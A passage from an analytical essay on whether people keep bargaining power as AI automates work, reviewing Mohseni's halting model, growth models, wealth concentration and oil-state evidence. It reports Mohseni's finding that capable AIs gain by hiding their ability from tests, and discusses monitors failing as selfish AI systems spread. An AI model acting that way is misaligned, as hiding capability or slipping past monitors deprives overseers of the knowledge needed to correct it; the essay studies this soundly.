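Mohseni adds a second period to the model to show what both sides lose to the commitment problem when one of them is growing stronger. Suppose θ is 0.5 today and people get 0.70, as in the second row of the table. They can halt AI development and keep this deal. If they let it continue, θ will rise to 0.85 and the AI's capability will double. Both sides would then gain from a deal that gave people a share of 0.28, because people would get 0.75 and the AI would produce nearly twice as much as it does now. But once θ is 0.85, the AI can do better on its own than by giving people that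 share, and the deal it would make gives them only 0.43. If people foresee this, they halt development, and both sides miss out on the gain.

A binding promise would prevent the loss if the AI made it in the first period, while people still had the option to halt. The terms of a later promise would reflect the AI's new strength. The model thus supports the view that people should seek protections while institutions still need them. Whether any real device could bind a much stronger party is a harder question that depends more on law and politics than on the model.

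Making the AI care somewhat about people does not necessarily prevent halts that leave both sides worse off. In a computed example, capability rises from 2 to 100, and Mohseni checks many combinations of later independence and bargaining strength. People choose such a halt in 65% of the combinations if the AI does not care about them, and in 86% if its level of care, α, is 0.8. The more caring AI gives people a better deal in the first period, so they have more to lose by going on. These halts disappear only once α passes about 0.995.

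People also need to know when to stop an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew was highly capable, a capable AI gains by appearing weaker than it is, whether or not it cares about them. Mohseni shows that if hiding has a small enough downside for capable AIs, and they are not too common, all of them hide their ability, and people cannot learn from tests which AIs are capable. A company might have a similar reason to understate how many staff it could replace if it expected the news to provoke a strike or a new law.

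In the model, "people" decide together whether to halt. Real populations would have to do so by passing laws, refusing planning permission or striking, while rival countries carried on. People's power to halt is therefore weaker in practice than Mohseni's two-period example assumes, and they may lose it well before employers stop needing them.

### Care in place of need

Once θ reaches 1, exchange cannot keep people at their old position, and unless they can impose large costs, only care can. Mohseni shows that α must then be at least:

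κ × x_h ÷ (κ × x_h + 0.63)

In the example, the requirement is 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. It rises with κ because the fifth of the resources that people need could produce more and more of what the AI wants. The exact figures depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, but the requirement approaches 1 whatever the units.

The result depends on the AI having insatiable goals, meaning that the value of extra resources to the AI keeps growing without limit, relative to their value to people. In Mohseni's computations, no case needed near-perfect alignment when the goal's value did not grow with capability. The assumption is doubtful for human owners' consumption, since a person can consume only so much. It is more plausible for companies competing for market share or states competing for military advantage, because a rival's gains can always create a use for more resources.

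AI systems that care about people also have to survive competition with systems that don't. Suppose generous systems leave people 20% of the resources, selfish systems leave nothing, and each type spreads in proportion to what it keeps. If monitors take half the resources of any selfish system they catch, they must catch more than 40% of them to stop them from spreading. If the monitors come from the same AI population, they catch fewer selfish systems as those systems become more common. For example, if the catch rate is 80% multiplied by the generous share of the population, generous systems win only while they are more than half the population. The same arithmetic could apply to generous and selfish companies under a regulator that recruits from the industry it oversees.

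### How far the assumptions hold

Mohseni derives what follows if the AI's independence and bargaining strength rise, but does not estimate how likely those changes are. The results cannot serve as forecasts because they vary with the values assumed. In a sweep of 16,384 combinations of values, the condition on θ held in 62%, while exchange alone kept people above their old position in 37%. The AI's bargaining strength accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, and Mohseni states that they are not probabilities.

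The argument depends mostly on the assumption of rising independence. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) judges it plausible that within five to ten years a population of AI systems could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the date in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, and Lee believes it might never happen. They disagree about, for example, how good humanoid robots will become and how much practical knowledge is unwritten.

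Self-sufficiency is a different threshold from the one in the model, though. An AI economy that could survive without people, but at a tenth of its normal output, would have a θ of only 0.1, so people would keep a great deal of leverage over it. A company that still needs 2,000 engineers and technicians, on the other hand, is far from self-sufficient but may be almost completely independent of the other 100,000 people it used to employ. Most workers could therefore lose their leverage long before Lee was proved wrong about self-sufficiency.

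### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply that people will have work even if AI is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith makes this case in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 Noahpinion post that he reissued with clarifications in 2026. Suppose an AI doctor produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour appointment and a human doctor produces $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000. It is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human doctor to see the patient. The human doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, meaning she gives up less by doing it. Smith argues that more abundant AI does not change this, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for its computing power.

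The argument works only if AI is limited by something that does not limit people equally. Computing power meets this condition because nobody needs advanced chips to stay alive, but energy does not, because people need it to live. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI short of energy would rather do a job itself than spend more energy keeping a person alive to do it. They add that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for example by developing fusion power, and then be limited by chips again. Smith accepts the danger and gives the example of horses, which lost out once motor vehicles offered a more profitable use for the urban land and human care that horses needed.

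Mohseni replies that comparative advantage proves only that people add something, which means θ is below 1. If they add 12% to output, they can get at most 12% of the resources, which gives them a payoff of 0.45 in the example. They get less if they can undercut one another. Everyone could have a job and wages could still be far below today's.

This reply is weaker in a fast-growing economy. If AI made resources 20 times as productive in people's hands, instead of five times, 12% of those resources would be worth up to 0.91. Mohseni also takes θ as given, whereas in Smith's account the value of human work depends on how scarce computing power is, which markets and governments both influence. Smith now favours legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use. Such limits could preserve the value of human work, but people would need enough political power to pass them and keep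 them in force. They would then be relying on that power as well as on comparative advantage.

### Cheap abundance and being left alone

Growth might also make people so cheap to support that nobody would bother to take from them. In the model, a higher s reduces x_h, so exchange can work at higher levels of independence. Mohseni agrees, but answers that an AI that neither needs people nor cares about them still loses a little by leaving them anything. Growth therefore lowers the cost of supporting people without giving such an AI a reason to do it.

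With human owners, a small motive might be enough. If people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, the care required would stop rising. If the two were equal, it would stay at about 0.73 even against the strongest bargainer. That is still a lot of care in Mohseni's units, and people need a minimum amount of land and food to live. People may also want more than consumption. Mohseni shows that if they value being able to correct the AI, it must care about them somewhat to accept correction, even when its goals are limited, and must care more the better the correction works. Similarly, an owner willing to pay for everyone's food might still refuse to give them a vote on how to run the company.

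Alternatively, an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. δ would then be zero, and people could keep their 0.63. Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would be no worse off if the AI left them alone. But δ could be positive even without a war, because the AI could leave people with less by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

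The outbidding argument doesn't account for who owns those things. If AI companies bid up the price of farmland, farmers who own their land become richer, while tenants and people who buy food become poorer. So δ might be close to zero, or negative, for landowners and large for everyone else. Being left alone is worth most to people who have enough property to live on and courts that will protect it.

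### Law, and rights for AI systems

The economist Robin Hanson, as Mohseni summarises him, trusts in shared law. If all parties accept it, people can live on income from what they own, whatever the AI values. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Today's law treats an AI system as property that its owner may switch off or reprogram. This would give both a capable system with different goals and its owners a reason to attack first.

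They illustrate this with a game. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. With enforceable contracts, the two sides can trade and get 3 each per round, for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 rounds, each has more than the 5,000 it would have got from a successful attack. They argue that a right not to be switched off would not have the same effect, because it benefits one side at the other's expense and people would be tempted to withdraw it later.

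The sum leaves out impatience. If each side valued every round 0.1% less than the last, the endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking a peaceful partner would be worth more. With billions of trades a year, the discount on each could be tiny, but the result is less secure than the total of 1,667 rounds suggests. Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome even in this version of the model, since neither side wants to be the only one not attacking.

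Salib and Goldstein concede that their proposal fails for an AI so powerful that it neither needs people nor fears them. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." To delay the arrival of such an AI, they would forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence. They also suggest developing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which in Mohseni's terms would raise γ. Like Mohseni, they want people to act early, by granting the rights before AI becomes dangerous. People would be giving something up by granting them then, so the grant would be a believable sign of good faith.

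Mohseni objects that trade restrains the AI only while trading is worth more to it than breaking the law, and the gains from trading with people vanish as θ approaches 1. After that, the law would need an enforcer to hold. If the enforcer were another AI, whether it cared about people would matter, so the same problem would arise with the enforcer.

This gives too little weight to one reason law lasts, which is that powerful parties also need protection from one another. A company that employs nobody may still depend on courts to enforce its contracts. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AI systems would stay loyal to a legal settlement partly because it protected them from each other. But courts can protect the powerful from one another without doing much for anyone else. Property law coexisted for centuries with slavery and with electorates made up of a few rich men.

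Giving AIs rights could also weaken people's bargaining power. *Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it needs to exist. Control of computing power is one of the few sources of leverage people might keep, and this proposal would give part of it away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that if AI rights are subject to due process and balanced against other interests, they can coexist with the power to shut a dangerous system down. That approach would preserve more of people's leverage, provided the process was fast enough to use.

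If AI remains a tool, rights for AI do nothing directly for workers or citizens, who are bargaining with its owners. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a later proposal that comes closer to their problem, would require AI agents to act through registered companies that AI systems run and identifiable people own. If these companies accumulated most of the economy's wealth, the paper notes, governments could tax and redistribute their assets. A public register would make the assets easier to find and tax. But the government would no longer need most people's work, and it might keep the money unless voters could make it share.

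## Economic models of automation and the concentration of wealth

Mohseni's model takes as given how well an AI can manage without people. Growth models help show what that might depend on, because they calculate how much labour would still add to output as machines improved. Most leave out bargaining and assume that firms compete, workers earn what their labour adds, and owners earn what their machines add. They therefore show how far markets alone could shift income from workers to owners, before anyone used wealth to change the rules.

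### How easily machines replace people

Who gains depends above all on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap machines for people. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using about 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. The usual way to put this into a model is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

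output = A × (c × K^r + (1 − c) × L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Let K and L both start at 1 and c be 0.35, so that owners of capital begin with 35% of income and workers with 65%. Capital per worker then grows tenfold while technology stays the same. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^0.35 × L^0.65, multiplied by A.)

| σ | Capital's share of income | Output | Average pay | Total income from capital |
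|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | × 1.5 | × 2.1 | × 0.2 |
| 1 | 35% | × 2.2 | × 2.2 | × 2.2 |
| 2 | 63% | × 3.1 | × 1.8 | × 5.6 |
| No limit (perfect substitutes) | 84% | × 4.2 | × 1.0 | × 10 |

If the number of machines grows tenfold, the effect on their owners depends on σ, which measures how easily machines can substitute for workers. When σ is 0.5, machines are of little use without people to work them. Each machine then earns about 2% of what it did before, so owners as a group end up poorer and workers' income rises by more than total income does. When σ is 2, each machine still earns more than half of what it did, so owners' total income rises more than fivefold.

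Pay does not fall in any row, even with perfect substitutes. Labour's share can collapse without pay falling, so predicting a fall in pay requires further assumptions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI that competes with workers while both rely on other equipment. In this model, more AI cuts labour's share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour passes 1, but it cuts pay only above about 3. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers the extreme case of machines that can do anything a person can, and predicts that wages will fall as these machines accumulate.

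Historical evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, below 1. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two methodological problems. But these estimates describe past machines and buildings, not AI. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) makes the same point about a US estimate of 0.5–0.7. Substitution could be easier with a robot that can do a weaver's whole job than with a loom, which still needs a weaver.

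### The end of a self-correcting process

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless wars, heavy taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt the process, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, a build-up of capital has limited its own effect on inequality. Extra hammers are worth little without extra workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. Under full automation, robots could use the extra hammers, so a build-up of capital would no longer limit inequality in this way.

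Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It equals half the average gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by the mean. The US coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42, so two randomly chosen incomes differ on average by 84% of the mean. The coefficient for wealth is 0.75. They first gave it as 0.83, then changed it after the report they relied on went offline.

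If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect more inequality than that, because people at different levels of wealth own different things. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house adds nothing to an automated economy. Company shares would gain much more. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half owns 1%. Those four figures give a Gini of 0.9 for stock ownership. The true figure is probably higher, since holdings within the top 1% are surely unequal too. For comparison, the highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

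If everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, but differences in saving and returns would keep it rising. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one at 10% a year and the other at 8%. After a century, the first is about six times as rich. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) describes earlier work by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo that also links automation to the concentration of wealth through a gap in returns.

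Richer investors can earn more partly because many fast-growing companies, including AI start-ups, do not sell shares to the public. Private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this to the growing importance of technology and other assets that outsiders find hard to value. AI could reverse the trend by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. The gap in returns is therefore less certain than the end of the self-correcting process.

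Trammell and Patel add that, without wages, a family that squandered its fortune would have almost no way to recover it. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have been catching up with rich ones by importing machines and methods that make their plentiful labour more productive. That would no longer work if labour added little to output.

### Pay tied to the cost of computing

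Total pay could still be higher than before automation. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computers can do all useful work, directly or by controlling machines, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, which does not. In his model, computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

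A firm won't pay a person more than it would cost to have computers do the same work. If replacing an accountant for a day takes computing that could otherwise produce $200 of output, the accountant's pay settles at about $200 a day. Work that only people do pays less than the computing needed to automate it would cost, or firms would automate it. As computing expands, output grows but pay stays roughly the same, so labour's share of income tends to zero. In another version of Restrepo's model, AI does scientific research, and the production formula implies that pay would keep rising with technology, though more slowly than output.

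Labour's share of income could collapse long after AI learned to do all work, because there may not be enough computers to replace everyone. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. At 10^17 each, the brains of four billion workers would perform 4 × 10^26 operations a second, 400,000 times the capacity of today's computers. The comparison is crude, since an AI system may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

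Restrepo proves that total pay would be at least as high as in an economy without any AI. If it were lower, a representative group of workers could move to an area without AI, produce as they had before and earn their old wages. This argument fails if land or energy is scarce, because the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo replies that wages plus income from such resources would still rise, and that people own the resources. But tenants own none of the land, so they could still end up worse off.

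In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that the proof compares full automation with none. Workers already benefit from partial automation, and it is unclear whether they would gain from automating the remaining work. The response cites evidence that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

Individual workers could also gain or lose leverage abruptly. In Restrepo's model, pay changes gradually if a shortage of computing power limits automation. But if nobody yet knows how to automate a task, workers who can do it may earn a large premium. Their pay drops suddenly when someone finds a method, so they would benefit from negotiating long contracts before then.

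Workers could lose their bargaining power even if total pay rose. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that in the world he models "we would not be missed." If everyone in that world went on strike, output would fall only by labour's tiny share. In Mohseni's terms, θ would be close to 1.

### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht thinks a high capital share is plausible but a share of 100% is an extreme case, which he says could arise in two ways. One is for machines to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, which he says would make labour worthless. But people could still earn a wage, as the table and Restrepo's model both show, because an employer would still hire a person who cost no more than the machine. Labour's share would then tend to zero only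 if the number of machines kept growing.

The other way is for capital to keep growing faster than labour forever. Investors will buy more machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and rewards them for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware replaces it, and investors might want another 3% for waiting. The next machine would then have to earn 33% of its price a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, capital would stop growing, perhaps with its share of income at 70% or 80%.

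The argument about obsolescence is weaker than it looks, because productive capacity can keep growing even when every machine is soon out of date. A chip loses value quickly because next year's chip does more for the same money, so an investor who replaces it gets more computing power per dollar. A lasting shortage of land, energy or materials would limit growth more firmly.

Workers would keep considerable leverage if Albrecht is right. Suppose capital's share levels off at 80% and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 2. The production function then implies that output would drop by 36% if everybody stopped working, although wages make up only 20% of income. Workers would therefore have more leverage than their share of income suggests, but only if they acted together, because a single worker who left would reduce output only by what that worker added.

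*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that seeing, moving and handling objects may take far more computing than mathematics does. If some essential physical tasks therefore stay too costly to automate, workers could keep a positive share of income even as the economy grows. This would help people who do physical work, such as plumbers, more than those who do office work, such as tax advisers.

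Albrecht also objects to the global tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose. If savers insist on 4% after tax, a 50% tax means that capital must earn 8% before tax. Firms then build fewer machines, so each worker has fewer to work with and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less. His objection is a good reason for caution while most people live on wages. But it leaves out the revenue, which the government could give to the workers who lost pay. And once wages are a tiny part of income, people would lose little if wages fell.

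Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, doubts the whole scenario in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. If AI can do everything, he argues, everyone can have everything, and it may not matter who owns the robots. He also expects new kinds of work. In 1810, 81% of the US population worked in agriculture, compared with about 1% two centuries later, and the farmers' descendants found jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He thinks people will want things like art, conversation and podcasts because a human made them.

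Trammell and Patel allow for jobs that only humans can do. They say full automation requires only that machines offer alternatives to this work close enough that customers don't shift most of their spending to the human version. Whether people are that attached to human work depends on taste, and Ben Thompson could be right about much of this. But his view is less reassuring about bargaining power. If a few people owned most wealth, many artists and entertainers would depend on a few patrons, and a patron who enjoys live music could still choose among thousands of musicians.

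### Higher pay from a smaller share

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a falling labour share has usually been good for pay. Hourly pay is labour's share multiplied by output per hour, so it rises when growth in output per hour more than offsets the fall in the share, as in the third row of the table. They estimate that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all 12 industrialised countries they studied, including the United States. For the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share would raise pay by about 2.4%, and they attribute 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the share's decline.

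The estimates are less solid than the principle. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, so its results depend on the unit used for capital. The US result is consistent with capital measured in dollars. If capital were measured in thousands of dollars, the same coefficients would show pay falling along with labour's share.

The effect on pay also depends on why labor's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik assume competitive markets, in which the share falls because of better technology or more capital. They note that if it fell because companies had gained market power, pay would fall too. Even if pay rose, as it does in Restrepo's model, people could still lose bargaining power.

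### Would competition pass the gains to customers?

If many companies sold similar AI systems, competition would push prices down towards costs, and customers would get much of the benefit. There are precedents for this. Trammell and Patel observe that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried, not to rail engineers or owners.

The people whom AI replaces could still lose. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models three groups of workers: those AI can replace, such as translators; those who build AI; and those AI helps but can't replace, such as nurses. In the model, when AI companies compete, goods get cheaper, but translators' pay falls by more, so they can buy less. Nurses' pay rises in line with the economy, and AI builders' pay rises faster. Under a monopoly, AI costs more and spreads more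 slowly, so translators lose less, but the economy produces less.

Competition would not prevent the shift from labour to capital. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income is zero even though the economy is perfectly competitive. Competition can eliminate a dominant AI company's extra profit, but the owners of chips, power stations and land would still earn an ordinary return on them. How the gains were divided between customers and owners would then depend on how scarce those assets were.

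### What the models assume about politics

The economic results depend on political conditions that the models mostly take for granted.

| Work | Economic result | Political assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Patel | Wealth grows ever more concentrated once capital can replace labour | States protect property for generations and do little to redistribute it |
| Restrepo | Pay settles at or below the cost of replacement computing | Owners of computing don't use political power to pay people less than they add |
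| Autor and Kausik | Pay can rise while labour's share falls | Competition survives the growth of capital's share |
| Jackson and Kanik | The gains are large enough to compensate the workers who lose | Governments are willing and able to tax the winners |

Critics most doubt the assumption that property law will stay stable. Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine that such capable AI would still be governed by the property rules of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also asks why AI systems would not end up owning the capital themselves. If the rules did change, most people could end up better off, for example if voters shared out the robots, or worse off if whoever controlled the security forces seized them.

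Thompson and colleagues question the assumption in Restrepo's model that workers are paid the value of what they add. If shareholders in AI companies became rich enough to dominate politics, they might be able to change how income is divided, and workers might no longer get that value. Restrepo's proof that total pay rises would then no longer apply, because it relies on competitive wages.

### From wealth to bargaining power

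A company with large reserves may be able to outlast workers with a month's savings in a dispute. Automation would add to this advantage by letting production continue during the dispute. *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (Arnoud, 2019) found in US survey data that the threat of automation was associated with lower pay even where firms had not adopted it. This supports Leduc and Liu's argument that the option to automate weakens workers before firms use it. The association was stronger where unions were more common, which fits the idea that workers with the best terms have the most to lose.

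Workers also have some leverage as savers, because their bank deposits and pension funds help to pay for investment. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine income can pay for further automation without workers' savings. In their model, investors may begin to rely less on workers' money while it is still useful, because they expect wages to shrink. Breakaway can happen without low pay, because as AI takes over more tasks, job losses can reduce total labour income even if average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. People in those jobs might then see little reason to act together with people who had lost theirs.

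Concentrated ownership could also leave fewer employers competing for workers. If a technician adds $40 an hour at either of two firms, competition can push the wage close to $40. If one firm buys the other, it only needs to offer slightly more than the technician's next best option. This loss of competition depends on whether companies merge or drive one another out. Unequal wealth alone doesn't cause it, since a few rich families could own shares in thousands of competing companies. Jackson and Kanik cite work by Korinek and Vipra on how economies of scale could concentrate AI markets.

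A company that controls an essential service can have more power than other companies with the same revenue. Trammell and Patel note that two firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, with little effect on inequality. Those firms have little leverage because people can eat something else. A company that ran the AI systems behind a country's hospitals, payments and tax collection could threaten to withdraw the service or raise the price, even if it earned no more than the carrot growers. A government without a replacement would find it hard to refuse its demands. A government could guard against this by keeping a second supplier.

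Wealth can become political power through lobbying, campaign money and the media. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) warn of a loop in which inequality gives elites more influence over government, and a weakened democracy does less to reduce inequality. They say reforms such as public funding of campaigns could still avert this. The investor Paul Graham, quoted by Mowshowitz, once maintained that technology billionaires did not try to tilt elections, pay for pardons or buy up news media to promote their views. He now says that some do, but that it is still rare. Neither source measures how much a given fortune can influence policy, and rich people with rival businesses often lobby against one another.

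Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. Mowshowitz agrees that a small tax could support everyone in great comfort, but says payments to people without leverage would amount to charity.

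Trammell and Patel also count on the leverage people get from being able to do harm, an ability that may remain widespread after most labour has lost its value. Kulveit replied that biological weapons, one of their examples, threaten people more than they threaten a state run by machines. Trammell and Patel want citizens to have enough power to demand a say in the world's laws, but not to hold the world to ransom. They compare this power to physical fitness, which people once got from their work and now have to get at the gym. But nobody loses when a neighbour goes to the gym, whereas the owners of an automated economy might lose a great deal if everyone else had a say in how to run it.

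## Historical evidence from oil states, mass armies and the spread of the vote

No government has ever been able to do without people's work, so there is no direct historical test of full automation. But some rulers have needed their people much less than others, and some have suddenly needed them more. A government funded mainly by oil needs little tax from its citizens. Governments fighting the two world wars needed millions of young men at once. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, European elites gave the vote to poorer men, perhaps because they needed or feared them.

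### How oil money could weaken citizens

An oil-exporting state earns most of its revenue from foreign buyers and needs only a small workforce to produce it. Drago and Laine treat such rentier states as a warning about AI. Hossein Mahdavy had already observed in 1970, writing about Iran, that a government with oil money could expand without taxing its citizens, which left it free to bribe some groups and coerce others. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace how later writers condensed this into "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American colonists' slogan.

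*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways oil might do so. People who pay little tax may have less reason to demand a say in government. The government can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and it can crowd out or suppress independent groups before they make demands. Ross groups these mechanisms as the rentier effect. Oil revenue can also pay for soldiers and police. And a country that grows rich on oil may never develop the education and specialised work that, in Ross's summary of an older theory, gave people elsewhere more "bargaining power against elites". This last mechanism is closest to the argument about AI, because it depends on whether anyone needs people's work.

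The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted the point about tax, writing that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy.

### Statistical tests

Ross used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to test how well a state's fuel exports, as a share of national output, predicted its democracy score five years later. The score ran from 0 to 10, and he controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and the state's earlier score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in the mid-1990s, with fuel exports worth about 45% of output, scored about 1.5 points lower. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other farm products did not, which fits the theory, since farming employs many more people and brings the government less money.

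Oil did much less harm in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people that had no oil starts exporting $10 billion of it a year. Ross's model predicts that the country's score will fall by 0.93 over five years if its income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 if it is $8,000.

Ross had less success in showing why oil had this effect. The effect shrank by 17% when he allowed for taxes and by 6% when he allowed for military spending, so most of it remained unexplained. More seriously, a footnote reports that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past.

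A country with a weak state and few industries might be both reliant on oil and undemocratic without one having caused the other. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. They first graphed the history of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Democracy tended to fall as reliance rose in only eight of them, while the two rose together in 19 and showed no clear pattern in 26. They then ran statistical tests, the largest of which covered 163 countries. They found no sign that resources led to authoritarian rule, and many of the results pointed the other way.

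Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied, using the same data, that comparing oil states only with their own past is not enough. Oil states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil moved further and faster, and only the gap between the two groups shows oil's effect. They also argued that there was little oil to study for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918. Four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006.

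More important for the rentier theory, foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of the producers, and at five times the rate of those producing more than $500 per head.

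Oil's harm to democracy after 1980 still appeared when Andersen and Ross compared countries with their own past, but it was modest. An increase in oil income of about $2,600 per head was associated with a one-point fall over five years on a democracy scale of 0 to 100. When they dated the change to 1984 instead, the fall was 4.7 points. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within countries. Andersen and Ross think their figures understate the harm because they combine autocracies and democracies, and other studies find that oil keeps autocracies in place but has no average effect on democracies. They acknowledge that they can't prove nationalisation caused the change.

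Having oil may have mattered less than who collected the money. The same could be true of AI. To become independent of its people, a government would have to be able to take a large part of AI companies' profits, not just have the companies operate in its territory.

Smith and Waldner explain why scholars still disagree about oil's effect on democracy. Some test whether oil makes countries less democratic, and others whether it keeps existing autocracies in power, which is how Ross stated the finding in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013). They also measure oil wealth differently. For example, oil exports as a share of output make poor countries look especially rich in oil, because their output is small. Few studies deal convincingly with the possibility that politics also affects oil production.

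The effect also varies by region. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled, and those in Southeast Asia split between democracies and firm dictatorships. Smith and Waldner conclude that the curse, if it exists, is almost entirely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Even there they suspect survivorship bias, which comes from counting only the cases that lasted, and they find no curse among the small Gulf principalities once they correct for it. Ross's early figures partly support their conclusion, since the effect of oil fell by about 60% but remained significant when he accounted separately for the Arabian Peninsula.

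Oil revenue probably helped some autocrats survive after 1980, especially in the Gulf, but there is little evidence that it generally brings down democracies. Venezuela is still a reason for caution. Some scholars credit oil with sustaining its democracy for decades, but in this century elected presidents dismantled that democracy while relying on the same revenue.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway is the usual counterexample. It had been under constitutional government for more than a century when it found large amounts of oil at the end of the 1960s. Aidt and Jensen (2011) note in *Workers of the World, Unite!* that Norway kept a liberal constitution and control over its own voting rules during its union with Sweden, which ended in 1905. It had parties, courts and a tax system before the oil money arrived, and voters could remove a government that misused the money.

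The Gulf states had little of this. Smith and Waldner report that the earliest studies stressed that the region was unusual in having no substantial state structures before the mid-twentieth century and no class of large landlords to bargain with the ruler. In Kuwait, merchants did provide some check on the ruler. According to research by Jill Crystal that Ross cites, the discovery of oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. The merchants' influence had depended on custom and on the ruler's circumstances, and it shrank when those changed.

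Earlier institutions explain part of this contrast, but Norway also never depended on oil as heavily. In the mid-1990s fuel exports were worth 13% of its output, compared with 34% in Saudi Arabia and 46% in Kuwait. Most Norwegians still worked in other industries and paid tax on their earnings, so the government still needed them. Norway's institutions may be part of the reason for that too, since its governments chose to save much of the oil money and keep taxing. Norway's experience shows that a strong democracy can cope with a windfall that adds to a working economy, but we can't tell from it what would happen if the windfall replaced the economy.

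Kuwait also suggests that people can live well even when the state has little need for their work. Its citizens receive public jobs and generous subsidies. The state relies more on foreign workers, who outnumber citizens and do much of the labour, but gives them far fewer rights. Citizens' political power is still insecure, however. In 2024 the emir suspended the elected parliament for up to four years.

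### Why elites shared the vote

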